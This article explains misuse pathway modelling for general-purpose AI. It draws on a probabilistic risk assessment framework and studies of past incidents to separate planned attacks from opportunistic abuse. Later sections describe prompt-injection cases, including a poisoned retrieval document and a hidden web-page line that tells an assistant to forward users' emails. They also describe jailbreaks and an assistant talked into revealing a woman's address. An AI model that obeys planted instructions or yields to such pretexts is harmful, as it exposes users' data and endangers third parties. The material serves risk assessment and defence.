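# Modelling how general-purpose AI is misused: targeted attacks and opportunistic abuse

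## What misuse pathway modelling is

Misuse pathway modelling is a way to work out in advance how people could use an AI system to do harm. An assessor writes down a chain of steps, called a misuse pathway, that starts with a property of the system, continues with a person misusing it, and ends with somebody losing money, privacy, health or something else of value. The assessor can then estimate how likely each step is and how severe the harm would be, and look for where a safeguard would break the chain.

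Assessors mostly build these chains for general-purpose AI systems. In the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the term covers systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. Developers never planned for some of those tasks, which makes misuse hard to foresee. In an afternoon, a developer could probably list most ways to abuse a program that only reads chest X-rays, but not most ways to abuse an assistant that writes code, browses the web and sends email. Malicious use is one of three broad categories of risk in the 2026 edition of that report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

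### Misuse, hazard and harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetent use, which lack that intention. For example, a clerk misuses a chatbot by having it forge receipts, but not by unknowingly copying a wrong figure from it into a tax return. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" depends on values, which makes misuse a contentious and political idea, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. An assessor also has to decide which uses count as harmful before starting, because a list of misuses will not persuade readers who consider those uses legitimate.

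A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, though not all risk analysts use the word this way. Training material from the Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, defines a hazard as a departure from normal conditions, such as a flood, or as something physically harmful, such as fission products. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word for the outcome that the analysis is meant to prevent. The Idaho usage suits misuse better because it separates the hazard from the harm. For example, an assistant that accepts any document from any stranger is a hazard even if it never causes harm, such as a leak of somebody's private files.

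### Where the two kinds of misuse come from

The division into targeted attacks and opportunistic abuse comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025). They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a US nonprofit, and call their framework PRA for AI. The division appears in one sentence of section 2.2, in a long list of things that make AI risk hard to assess. They write that analysts of intentional misuse must model both "sophisticated targeted attacks leveraging system competencies and opportunistic abuse exploiting system limitations". They do not define the terms there, and they set out no separate procedure for either kind of misuse.

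A targeted attack is misuse that somebody plans in advance, against a chosen victim or for a chosen harmful end. Opportunistic abuse is misuse by somebody who takes an opportunity when it appears, with little planning and often no particular victim in mind. A competence is something the AI system does well that a misuser can use. A limitation is an error, blind spot or missing safeguard that a misuser can exploit.

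In a targeted attack, a fraudster might choose one company's finance director, have an AI assistant research her colleagues, and send her a convincing request for payment. This works because the assistant researches and writes well. In opportunistic abuse, a shopper might discover that a store's chatbot grants a refund to anyone who claims to be staff, and take one without having planned to. He exploits a missing check. But people also plan attacks that exploit such weaknesses, so targeted attacks don't always depend on what the AI does well.

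Opportunistic abuse is narrower than the similar-sounding "untargeted misuse", which Wisakanto and colleagues list in an appendix as one way a risk can spread. Their category includes careless use, which is not misuse at all on Anderljung and Hazell's definition. Opportunistic abuse excludes careless use because it is a form of intentional misuse.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI adapts a method that engineers developed for reactors and rockets. PRA gives numerical answers to three questions, listed in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Wisakanto and colleagues trace its rise in aerospace to the Apollo programme. The NRC now describes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, WASH-1400, as a turning point for risk assessment in the nuclear industry. Before that study, American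 regulators had relied mainly on experience, test results and expert judgement.

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, which is something that disturbs normal operation. Engineers essentially invented event trees for nuclear plants, according to *Risk Assessment*, a University of Idaho textbook (Borrelli, 2015). Examples of initiating events in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* include a burst cooling pipe and the loss of electricity from outside the plant.

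Take the loss of electricity. The plant needs power to keep its fuel cool, so the first branch concerns the emergency diesel generators, which either start or fail. If they fail, the crew either restores power in time or does not. Each route through the branches is an accident sequence, and the analyst multiplies along it. With purely illustrative figures, a plant might lose outside power once in 20 years, its generators might fail one time in 100, and its crew might then be too late one time in 10:

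0.05 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 per year

That comes to one case of damaged fuel in 20,000 years. The analyst judges whether this risk is acceptable and, if not, recommends design changes.

A fault tree runs backward from a harm. The analyst starts at the damaged fuel and works back to its causes, joining them with gates. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. For two causes A and B the arithmetic is:

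P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Analysts who forget the condition can badly underestimate the risk, because a flood that cuts the outside power may also submerge the generators, making their chance of failing far higher than one in 100. Analysts can also count the same risk twice when trees overlap. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that a loss of outside power also interrupts the normal supply of feedwater, so an analyst who draws a tree for each event must count the shared risk only once.

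Wisakanto and colleagues apply both directions to AI. Forward chaining works from the system to the harm, and backward chaining works from the harm to the system. The project's web page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests some possible initiating events. A hostile user might "jailbreak" the system, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules. Somebody might retrain it so that its behaviour changes. The system might also make up important information or suddenly gain abilities.

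This method is hard to transfer to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can take a modern AI system apart in this way, and that new kinds of harm have little or no failure history to consult. They therefore estimate in broad ranges instead of exact probabilities. Misuse adds another difficulty because people, unlike equipment, adapt. A person who finds one branch of the tree closed will often try another, so the probabilities on the branches depend partly on what the safeguards are.

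### Hazards from competence and from incompetence

The two kinds of misuse resemble a broader division in PRA for AI between competence-based hazards, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, and incompetence-based hazards, where it fails at something they do want. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate both with a system's reasoning ability, at the lowest of their six severity levels. In the competence example, the system combines knowledge from several fields into an effective new scam, which thieves use a handful of times to take about $20 million. In the incompetence example, the system gets stuck in outdated or flawed reasoning and people rely on it too much.

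Only the scam is misuse, because nobody in the example of flawed reasoning means any harm. The same is true of most ordinary errors. An incompetence-based hazard starts a misuse pathway when somebody notices the failing and exploits it. Competence-based hazards need not involve a misuser either, since a system can carry out a harmful plan that nobody intended. A misuse assessment therefore covers the part of each category that involves a person with bad intentions.

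One system can present both hazards because its abilities are uneven. People who are good at hard tasks are usually good at easy ones too, but this is often not true of AI systems. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in a 2023 study of consultants at work, called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier". It has persisted despite large gains in ability. A law blog's post, *AI Safety* (2026), reproduces the 2026 international report's finding that leading systems reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. An assessor therefore has to test both a system's strengths, which a capable criminal could use, and its errors, which leave openings for misuse.

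The worst cases may combine the two. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system that plans very well but has a poor grasp of side effects and its own safety rules, so it carries out unsafe plans competently. They also expect competence-based hazards to produce the larger harms, though they do not measure this. That is plausible for misuse, since a capable tool extends what a determined attacker can do. Their claim that failures are simpler to test for is easier to accept. Accuracy and robustness have established measures, but nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a system might do well.

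### The six elements of a pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues build every pathway from six elements. Their worked example is a poisoned document, taken from a 2025 Microsoft taxonomy of failures in AI agents. The target is an assistant that searches a store of documents before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), so anyone who can change the documents can change what the assistant reads.

1. The *source aspect* is the property from which the pathway starts. It can be a capability, a field of knowledge or an affordance, meaning a feature of the system's set-up that lets it act on its surroundings. In the example it is the assistant's ability to take outside documents into its knowledge base.
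2. The *source aspect-adjacent hazard* is the danger that lies closest to that property. Here a malicious person could slip in a document containing false data or hidden instructions.
3. The *intermediate steps* are the states through which the risk passes. The example has one: the assistant processes the document and stores it with the rest.
4. The *propagation operator* describes how the risk travels or changes between steps. Later, during a routine query, the assistant retrieves the corrupted text and takes an action that its owner never intended. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 operators but do not say which applies here. "Adversarial exploitation", their term for harm that follows when somebody crafts inputs against a system that is not robust, seems the best fit.
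5. The *terminal aspect-adjacent hazard* is the last stage before the harm. The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider.
6. The *terminal aspect* is the area of life in which the harm lands, in this case individuals' privacy and security. The harm itself is a breach of confidentiality.

The attacker in this example does not need an account with the assistant. He plants a document and waits for a legitimate user to ask an ordinary question. The example counts as misuse only if "use of AI" in Anderljung and Hazell's definition includes steering somebody else's system.

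The malicious actor appears only in the description of the second element, and the framework has no separate element for who the actor is, what they want or what else they need. Anderljung and Hazell start with the actor. In their "Misuse Chain", the actor acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, harm follows by some route, and society responds. They stress that the actor often needs more than AI. A design for a new toxin, for example, is dangerous only in the hands of someone who can also obtain the ingredients and make it. The omission matters little for accidents, but an assessor of misuse has to add the actor to the six elements, because a pathway that nobody has the motive or the means to follow carries little risk.

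### An illustrative assistant

A hypothetical general-purpose assistant serves as an example for the later steps of an assessment. It writes code, browses the web and sends email for its users. Each month it handles 10 million requests that involve installing software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. All figures about the assistant are illustrative.

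The system can write working programs, gather facts about a named person and write to that person fluently, all of which would be useful to a fraudster. Like many such systems, it sometimes gets a detail wrong and sometimes treats text on a web page as an instruction from its user. The monthly volume matters mainly because of these limitations. An error that occurs in one package request out of a million would still occur about ten times a month, and a patient attacker might be able to exploit it. Volume matters less to a fraudster targeting one victim, who needs only one account and a few good answers.

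## Deciding which kind of misuse a case is

The distinction between targeted attacks and opportunistic abuse depends on whether the person planned the misuse or took an opportunity as it arose, and on whether the misuse relied on something the system does well or something it does badly. Wisakanto and colleagues pair planning with competences and opportunism with limitations. But a person can also plan to exploit a system's errors or misuse its strengths on impulse, so an assessor has four combinations to consider.

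### The four combinations

Two studies of past incidents provide a case of each kind of misuse. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses press reports of people misusing AI that generates text, images, sound or video. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. Hoffmann wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

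| | Uses something the system does well | Exploits something the system does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Fraudsters used AI to pose as a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million, as Marchal and colleagues report. | Trolls coordinated complaints about minority creators on TikTok, where enough complaints could trigger automatic removal, as Hoffmann reports. |
| Opportunistic | Users of the forum 4chan made a voice generator imitate celebrities in hateful and violent clips, as Hoffmann reports. | Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that got round its safeguards and produced violent text and criminal instructions, as Hoffmann reports. |

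Neither study recorded how much planning went into a case, so the choice of row is a judgement. The video call is easy to classify because the fraudsters had to find out who the worker's colleagues were and prepare to imitate them. The 4chan users are the least certain case because they also chose whom to imitate. They count as opportunistic because nothing in Hoffmann's account suggests that they were pursuing those celebrities before they had the voice generator.

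TikTok's moderation software does one job, so it is not general-purpose AI. But general-purpose assistants can also face a planned attack on a limitation, a combination that Wisakanto and colleagues leave out of section 2.2. In the example of the poisoned document, an attacker prepares a file in advance to exploit an assistant that relies on whatever it reads.

### Gaps in the framework's wording

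An assessor who took section 2.2 literally would model only planned attacks that use competences and opportunistic abuse that exploits limitations. For the illustrative assistant, that covers a fraudster who has it research a finance director, and a user who stumbles on an error and exploits it. It leaves out an attacker who hides instructions on a web page because he knows that one company's staff will ask the assistant to read it. It also leaves out a man who, on impulse, asks the assistant where his former girlfriend lives now so that he can frighten her. In his case, the harm comes from the assistant doing its research well.

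Wisakanto and colleagues word the definitions differently in Appendix C, which lists the propagation operators. There, "targeted misuse" means intentional misuse for specific malicious purposes, "exploiting known functionalities or vulnerabilities". This includes the attacker with the web page, because it covers planned attacks on the system's weaknesses as well as planned use of its strengths. "Untargeted misuse" covers careless use and exploration of the system's abilities. Its definition does not require bad intentions or mention the system's errors.

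Appendix C therefore has no clear place for opportunistic abuse of a limitation, even though section 2.2 explicitly says to include it. The shopper who got a staff refund from a store's chatbot, for example, wasn't careless, and he had no malicious purpose until he found the gap. An assessor could file him under targeted misuse, since he knows about the gap by the time he takes the money. But the assessor might then estimate how many people set out to cheat the store, rather than how many customers might come across the gap, which is the number that matters. Filing him under untargeted misuse would group him with customers who misunderstand the refund policy, and the clearer instructions that would help them wouldn't stop him.

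Two other operators in the appendix, adversarial exploitation and "disalignment", partly address this gap. Adversarial exploitation is the use of crafted inputs. Disalignment applies when a third party deliberately removes a system's guardrails. Neither depends on planning, so an assessor can use either one for a determined attacker or a casual one.

Wisakanto and colleagues may not have meant the two passages to match, since section 2.2 lists difficulties and Appendix C lists ways a risk can spread. They may also have meant the pair in section 2.2 as the two ends of a range. Either way, it is better for an assessor to ask the two questions separately. The framework's search for hazards already covers competences, limitations and combinations of the two, so the assessor only has to add the question about planning.

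### Using a system or compromising it

Marchal and colleagues at Google divide misuse by whether a person exploits an AI system's capabilities or compromises the system itself. Someone might exploit its capabilities by having it copy a politician's voice, for example. They might compromise it by manipulating the text instructions it receives (prompt injection) or by poisoning its training data.

The researchers gathered reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and added a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. Two researchers independently read each report and identified its tactics, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

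Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting capabilities. The most common tactic was impersonation, usually with generated voices or video. People most often wanted to influence public opinion (27% of cases), make money from products and services (21%) or commit fraud (18%). Most of the misuse took little technical skill.

The imbalance is even greater outside research, where 210 of the 212 recorded uses of a tactic exploited capabilities. The study's breakdown of tactics by goal contains 30 uses of a tactic that compromises a system, but 28 of those were research demonstrations or tests. The other two involved Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures so that they spoil any model trained on them, and FreedomGPT, a chatbot without the usual restrictions. Even these two are debatable as misuse. An artist who uses Nightshade, for example, is trying to stop a developer from taking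 her work without permission.

Limitations still matter. A person can exploit one without compromising anything in a technical sense. The shopper got his refund by typing an ordinary sentence, and it is unclear which category his case falls into. Marchal and colleagues also warn that the press favours sensational cases and that companies may keep attacks private, so covert attacks are probably under-represented. Their cases end in March 2024, before assistants that browse, send email and run code came into wide use. An attacker has more to gain from compromising one of these assistants than one that only writes.

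The finding about skill is more relevant to the four combinations. If most misusers use what a system does well, without needing expertise, many of them may act on the spur of the moment. Opportunistic use of competences would then be common, although section 2.2 omits it. We can't tell from the study how common it is, because easy misuse can still be well planned. For example, a scam with a cloned voice takes little expertise but may take weeks to prepare.

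### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann's scope is wider because she includes harm that nobody intended. She derived six "mechanisms of harm" by closely studying more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200 from the database. The first three in the table involve someone who intends harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to cause harm. | Apps create sexual images of people without their consent. |
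| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against its developer's intentions. | State-backed hackers used ChatGPT for phishing. |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes the system leak information, misbehave or stop. | In an experiment, prompts made ChatGPT reveal phone numbers and addresses from its training data. |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased output. | An Arkansas programme's algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of its beneficiaries. |
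| Failures of human oversight | The people in charge do not catch or overrule the system's errors. | Software flagged 97% of English-test recordings as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid. |
| Integration harm | A working system causes harm in a setting that does not suit it. | Starbucks's scheduling software gave staff erratic hours at short notice. |

AI failures were the largest group in the random sample, with 89 incidents, though one incident can involve several mechanisms. Marchal and colleagues excluded failures with no discernible actor, so their findings are consistent with this result. Both studies rely on journalism, and neither shows how often each of the four combinations occurs.

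Hoffmann could not tell whether 48 incidents were harm by design or misuse, because outsiders generally cannot see which model a product runs on. With general-purpose AI, the answer also depends on which system the assessor is examining. Suppose somebody builds an app for undressing photographs on top of another company's image model. The app is harmful by design, but it is also a misuse of the image model. Anderljung and Hazell's definition covers both the app's maker and its customers, since they all intentionally use AI to do harm. An assessor of the underlying model should therefore count such apps as misuse.

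Attacks are harder to separate from misuse, because people often attack a system to misuse it. Criminals who want malware, for instance, try dozens of prompting strategies on models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Marchal and colleagues' scheme has the same overlap. They class jailbreaking as a compromise of the system, though a jailbreaker usually wants to use one of the system's capabilities.

A misuse assessment doesn't cover harm that nobody intended, but an assessor can still search incidents of such harm for weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. For example, if reviewers approve nearly everything that a program approves, a fraudster who gets past the program will probably get past the reviewers too.

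### Rules for mixed cases

Many real cases fit more than one of the four combinations. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, the hackers deceived Anthropic's Claude before they used its skills, and people who had the chatbot Grok undress women in photographs relied on both its image editing and its weak safeguards. Five rules, which follow from the definitions of the combinations, make such cases easier to sort.

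1. Check that somebody meant harm. If nobody did, the case is an accident. Hoffmann points out that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, so an assessor should keep a note of borderline cases instead of dropping them.
2. Ask which came first, the aim or the opening. Someone who wanted to harm a person or company and then looked for a way to do it has planned a targeted attack. Someone who noticed a weakness or a handy tool and then thought of a harmful use for it is an opportunist. He may still prepare a little afterwards, as when somebody registers a package name that coding assistants keep inventing.
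3. Ask what a fix would cost honest users. Without this rule, an assessor could call every misuse of a competence a "missing safeguard" and so turn every case into a limitation. If the developer can close the opening and leave honest users nearly everything they had, it is a limitation. A store that checks staff numbers before giving staff refunds takes nothing from its customers. If closing the opening would remove something that honest users need, such as fluent email, the misuse draws on a competence.
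4. Label each step of the pathway separately. A jailbreak exploits a limitation, and the malware that the system then writes draws on a competence. An assessor who records both has two places to look for a safeguard.
5. Give each person a separate pathway. The maker of an undressing app plans ahead, while a customer may act on impulse.

Only weaknesses in the AI system count as limitations. Marchal and colleagues observe that many scams work because people reasonably expect a familiar face or voice to be real. That is a weakness in the victim's situation, so the $25 million video call is still a misuse of competence even though the victim made a mistake.

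Suppose a stalker asks the illustrative assistant where a woman lives. It refuses at first, then finds her address once he claims to be her brother. He then has it write her a friendly email in the brother's name, asking when she will be home. He already wanted to find her when he opened the assistant, so this is a targeted attack. Writing the email draws on a competence, because millions of honest users need the assistant to write fluent email.

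The address is harder to classify. If the assistant stopped believing people who claim to be relatives, some real brothers would lose a way to find their sisters. Probably few people depend on the assistant for that, so the assessor could reasonably call this step a limitation. Another assessor might disagree, so the first should write down the reason.

Sometimes the evidence will not show which kind of misuse a case is. Marchal and colleagues describe their own readings of people's motives as educated guesses. When the evidence is inconclusive, an assessor should record the answer as unknown and model both possibilities, at least where they would lead to different safeguards.

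### When the label changes the safeguard

Whether a developer can simply repair the system often depends on whether the misuse exploits a competence or a limitation. Restricting a competence may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. At the time of their paper, for example, the image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Hoffmann expects a guardrail against phishing emails to block some innocent emails too, because the model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent. A developer may therefore do better to leave a competence in place and restrict who can use it, for example by checking customers against lists of known scammers. Others can try to protect potential victims. Marchal and colleagues suggest "prebunking", which in this case would teach people about AI-enabled deception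 before they encounter it.

The natural first response to a limitation is to repair it, but that may not be possible. Hoffmann warns that some weaknesses in AI models have no effective patch, that a patch can create new security problems, and that a defence against one attack may fail against a similar one. She advises developers and deployers to assume that parts of a system will be compromised, and not to base an important decision on a single input. For example, the illustrative assistant could ask its user to confirm before it acts on anything it read on a web page.

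Planning matters most for safeguards that work by being inconvenient. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, anyone could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. That might have stopped a casual user who had never edited code, but not someone with a plan and a few hours to carry it out. Similarly, limits on how many requests a user can make hamper large-scale abuse but hardly affect a fraudster with one victim.

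Restrictions work better against planners when they target things planners cannot easily replace. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of export controls that focus on the chemicals needed to make a toxin. They also suggest letting police with a warrant trace AI-generated text to its user, which could discourage misuse. This is likely to work better on people who think ahead about getting caught. But planners also adapt, and Marchal and colleagues expect ways of evading detection tools to improve along with the tools.

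Many safeguards near the end of the pathway work the same way whether the misuse is targeted or opportunistic. Social media platforms can recognise and remove known child sexual abuse images without knowing who made them or why. A company that phones the person who supposedly requested a large transfer, every time, has a good chance of stopping a fraud that relies on a fake video call, whether the fraudsters prepared for months or made a casual attempt with a new tool.

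The label also matters less when the possible harm is very large. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. None of these conditions depends on how much the misuser planned. If a system could design a new toxin, its developer would have reason to restrict that ability whether the user was an organised group or a resentful student.

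## Listing pathways from the system's properties

The four combinations help an assessor sort cases of misuse, but a system still in development has no cases yet, so the assessor has to work out the pathways from the system's capabilities, its knowledge and how its developer has set it up. PRA for AI lists such properties, which it calls aspects, and the assessor asks what harm could start from each one. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so their scan samples the whole range of hazards and covers each pathway in less depth than a specialist would.

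Adapted to misuse, the scan goes like this:

1. Choose the next aspect on the list.
2. Imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else about the system stays the same.
3. Ask what a person could do with the system if it performs well here, and what a person could get away with if it performs badly.
4. Write each answer down as a chain of steps that ends in a harm, and estimate its severity and likelihood.
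5. In a deeper assessment, combine the aspect with others and apply the propagation operators to produce variants.
6. Note why the search of this aspect has gone far enough, then move on.

### The taxonomy of aspects

The list is a hierarchy with five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 has four categories, level 1 divides them into ten aspect groups, and level 2 divides the groups into 61 aspects.

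| Category | What it covers | Aspect groups | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Reasoning, Agency, General Knowledge Structure, Environment Interaction, Richness of Engagement | 32, including Moral Reasoning, Situational Awareness and Multilinguality |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | High-risk Knowledge Domain | 5, including Software & AI Engineering and Life & Environmental Sciences |
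| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | Operational Affordance | 6, including Access Control and Speed & Scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm lands | Individual, Societal, Biosphere | 18, including individuals' Privacy & Security |

A pathway starts from one of the 43 aspects in the first three rows and ends in one of the 18 impact domains. Level 3 contains clusters of related hazards, and level 4 contains the individual hazards. The pathway for the poisoned document, for example, starts from Autonomous Data Management, an aspect in the Agency group. Planting the document is the level 4 hazard.

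The categories overlap on purpose, so the same hazard can appear under two headings. An assessor might identify phishing emails as a hazard when considering the system's knowledge of psychology, and again when considering its skill in conversation. Finding a hazard twice is better than missing it, as long as the assessor removes the duplicate before adding up the risks.

Assessors have to fill in much of levels 3 and 4 themselves. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields that already keep lists of threats. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, has an entry for phishing. An assessor can turn this into a hazard in which an AI system writes phishing messages for one chosen person, and file it under knowledge of psychology. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend using incident databases, consulting outside experts, and having people sort through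 ideas from a language model.

The published material gives assessors little help with these levels. Wisakanto and colleagues refer assessors to their workbook, a spreadsheet that guides them through the method, for examples of clusters and hazards. But the PRA for AI project listed both levels as upcoming features of the workbook and expected to release a version with clusters in June 2025. In November 2025, the project's home page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still pointed to the previous version. The list of aspects in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* also stops at level 2.

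The 2025 framework cites two forthcoming companion papers with Richard Mallah as lead author. One derives the taxonomy, and the other covers the "societal threat landscape", the whole set of routes by which AI could harm society and the natural systems that support it. Neither seems to have appeared by early 2026, and in March 2026 PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* still described the threat landscape paper as forthcoming. Outsiders therefore have little to help them check the claim that the taxonomy follows from first principles. The published list also doesn't define its aspects, so two assessors may read a name such as "Meta-agency" differently and should agree on its meaning before they start.

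### Raising one aspect at a time

Step 2 of the scan is bottleneck analysis. The assessor treats one aspect as the only thing preventing a harm, raises it to the highest level plausible for this system, and looks for the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. Changing one aspect at a time keeps the exercise manageable and shows the developer which aspects to test and watch.

The framework provides scales for this, with nine levels for each aspect. On the scale for World Model Richness, or how well the system represents the world, a system at level 3 can predict the direct consequences of its own outputs. At level 5 it can explore hypothetical situations and long-term effects, and at level 6 it can model what other intelligent agents might do. The step to level 6 matters most to a fraudster, because a system that could already write a payment request at level 3 could now anticipate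 the finance director's doubts and prepare an answer to each. The top of the scale is less useful, because it is hard to imagine a test for whether a system can extend its model to "alternate planes of existence", as level 8 describes.

The highest level an aspect can plausibly reach depends on the scope of the assessment. Assessors decide at the outset whether to cover a single build or a whole product line, including future versions, and over what period, such as one year or five. They must also allow for ways people may reconfigure the system. For example, an assessor covering one build of the illustrative assistant for one year can leave out next year's smarter model, but should include the possibility that a customer connects this year's build to payroll software.

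Wisakanto and colleagues apply the same analysis to impact domains, where they consider increases in society's vulnerability. If people lost their trusted ways of checking the news, fake reports would do more damage even if the AI system producing them had not improved. A misuse assessor can analyse a smaller target in the same way, such as a company that stops phoning its managers to confirm large transfers.

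For capabilities, the analysis considers only higher levels, so it is better at finding misuse of competences than of limitations. For example, an assessor who imagines an assistant with perfect knowledge of software will miss the possibility that it recommends a package that doesn't exist. The assessor can address this by also asking what a person could exploit if the system performed at the worst level plausible for it. This is less necessary for affordances, because giving a system more tools makes both its skills and its mistakes more useful to a misuser.

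### Asking who could profit from a failing

In Step 3, assessors apply the framework's competence-incompetence analysis, looking in each aspect for hazards from competence, hazards from incompetence, and mixtures of the two. To prompt assessors, the workbook has a Risk Detail Table with example harms at six levels of severity. Appendix F of the framework includes the part of this table covering the Reasoning group.

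People exploit the system in several of the competence examples. Besides the thieves with their new scam, somebody at level 3 uses the system's planning ability to attack critical infrastructure. In other examples in the row, nobody misuses the system. At level 2, for instance, a group of people comes to depend on it too much.

None of the incompetence examples, at any level of severity, involves an abuser. They are all errors, accidents or cases of misplaced trust. At level 3, flawed causal models lead to disastrous decisions in running a financial market or a nuclear plant. At level 4, the system overlooks key considerations and causes side effects such as pollution, with losses equivalent to $500 billion. At level 6, leaders rely on the system's geopolitical advice, which has serious blind spots.

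An assessor using the table to look for misuse could therefore list dozens of failings without thinking of a single case of opportunistic abuse. However, the excerpt covers only one of the ten aspect groups. The workbook's examples for Operational Affordance, which includes cybersecurity and access control, may well include people who exploit a weakness. An assessor should check the full table before assuming the rest has the same gap.

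The assessor can easily fill this gap by asking, for each limitation, who could profit from it and how that person would find out about it. For example, a trader might notice that the flawed model running a financial market always sells after a certain kind of headline, plant a false one, and buy cheaply. The failing is the same as in Appendix F, but the assessor now has a misuse pathway for it. "Profit" has to include revenge, attention and amusement as well as money, or the assessor would miss people like the 4chan users in Hoffmann's study. Where nobody seems likely to gain, the assessor can leave the failing to the people who assess accidents. A system that is slow to learn a museum's new opening hours, for instance, will annoy visitors, but it is hard to see who would exploit that.

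### Six pathways for the illustrative assistant

A short scan of the illustrative assistant shows what these steps produce. It covers one aspect from each of the three categories in which pathways start. The people and events are invented.

*Psychosocial Navigation* is a capability whose name suggests skill at reading people and adjusting to them. At its highest plausible level, the assistant could learn a manager's tone from a few public posts and write convincingly in his name for weeks. A fraudster who has already chosen a company's finance director as a target uses these messages to get her to pay a false invoice. At the worst plausible level, the assistant believes almost any story about who its user is. A tenant looking for his landlord's office number discovers that it gives home addresses to people who claim to be family. He says he is a nephew, then posts the address online to frighten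 the landlord.

*Software & AI Engineering* is an area of domain knowledge. If the assistant's knowledge of it were as strong as is plausible, it could write a working program from a one-line description for a user who doesn't understand the code. A pupil who uses it for homework realises that it could also write a program to guess passwords, and he tries one on his school's records. If the knowledge is patchy, the assistant sometimes recommends packages that don't exist. A programmer who notices it inventing the same name twice publishes a package under that name that steals passwords, and people who follow the assistant's advice install it.

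*Tool Accessibility* is an affordance, here covering the assistant's browsing and email. At the highest plausible level, the assistant could look up and write to thousands of people without supervision. An extortionist with a stolen list of a clinic's patients could use the assistant to find out where each patient works and send each one a personal threat. The weakness is that the assistant tends to follow instructions it finds in web pages. An attacker who knows that a firm's staff use the assistant to read a supplier's price list could hide a line in that page telling the assistant to forward their recent emails to him.

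| Pathway | Source aspect | Kind of misuse | Where the harm lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice | Psychosocial Navigation | Planned, uses a competence | Economic & Opportunities |
| Landlord's address | Psychosocial Navigation | Opportunistic, exploits a limitation | Privacy & Security |
| Password guesser | Software & AI Engineering | Opportunistic, uses a competence | Privacy & Security |
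| Invented package | Software & AI Engineering | Opportunistic, exploits a limitation | Privacy & Security |
| Threats to patients | Tool Accessibility | Planned, uses a competence | Psychological & Cognitive |
| Hidden instruction | Tool Accessibility | Planned, exploits a limitation | Privacy & Security |

All four combinations appear, although the scan covered only competences and limitations. The planning came from imagining a particular person, which is another reason to add the actor to the framework's six elements. Thinking about the actor also shows what each actor needs besides the assistant. The extortionist needs the stolen list, the attacker with the hidden instruction needs a way to edit the supplier's page, and the tenant needs nothing else.

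The taxonomy has impact domains for individuals, society and the biosphere, but none for a single company. The last column therefore places the false invoice under individuals' Economic & Opportunities, the closest fit.

### Pairing aspects

Assessors who consider aspects one at a time miss pathways that depend on two of them. For deeper assessments, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors use a grid in the workbook to consider aspects in pairs. For each pair, the assessor asks whether the combination makes a new pathway possible, makes an existing one worse, or changes the kind of harm.

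For example, the assessor might pair Tool Accessibility with Psychosocial Navigation. An attacker could use the hidden line on the price list to make the assistant write to the user's colleagues in the user's own style, asking them to look at the same page. If a colleague has the assistant read the page, the assistant sends the message to more people, so a leak from a few mailboxes becomes an attack that spreads through the firm. The attack needs both the limitation, because the assistant has to follow the instructions on the page, and the competence, because the email has to sound like its supposed sender. Wisakanto and colleagues expect such mixtures of strength and weakness to be a frequent source of new pathways.

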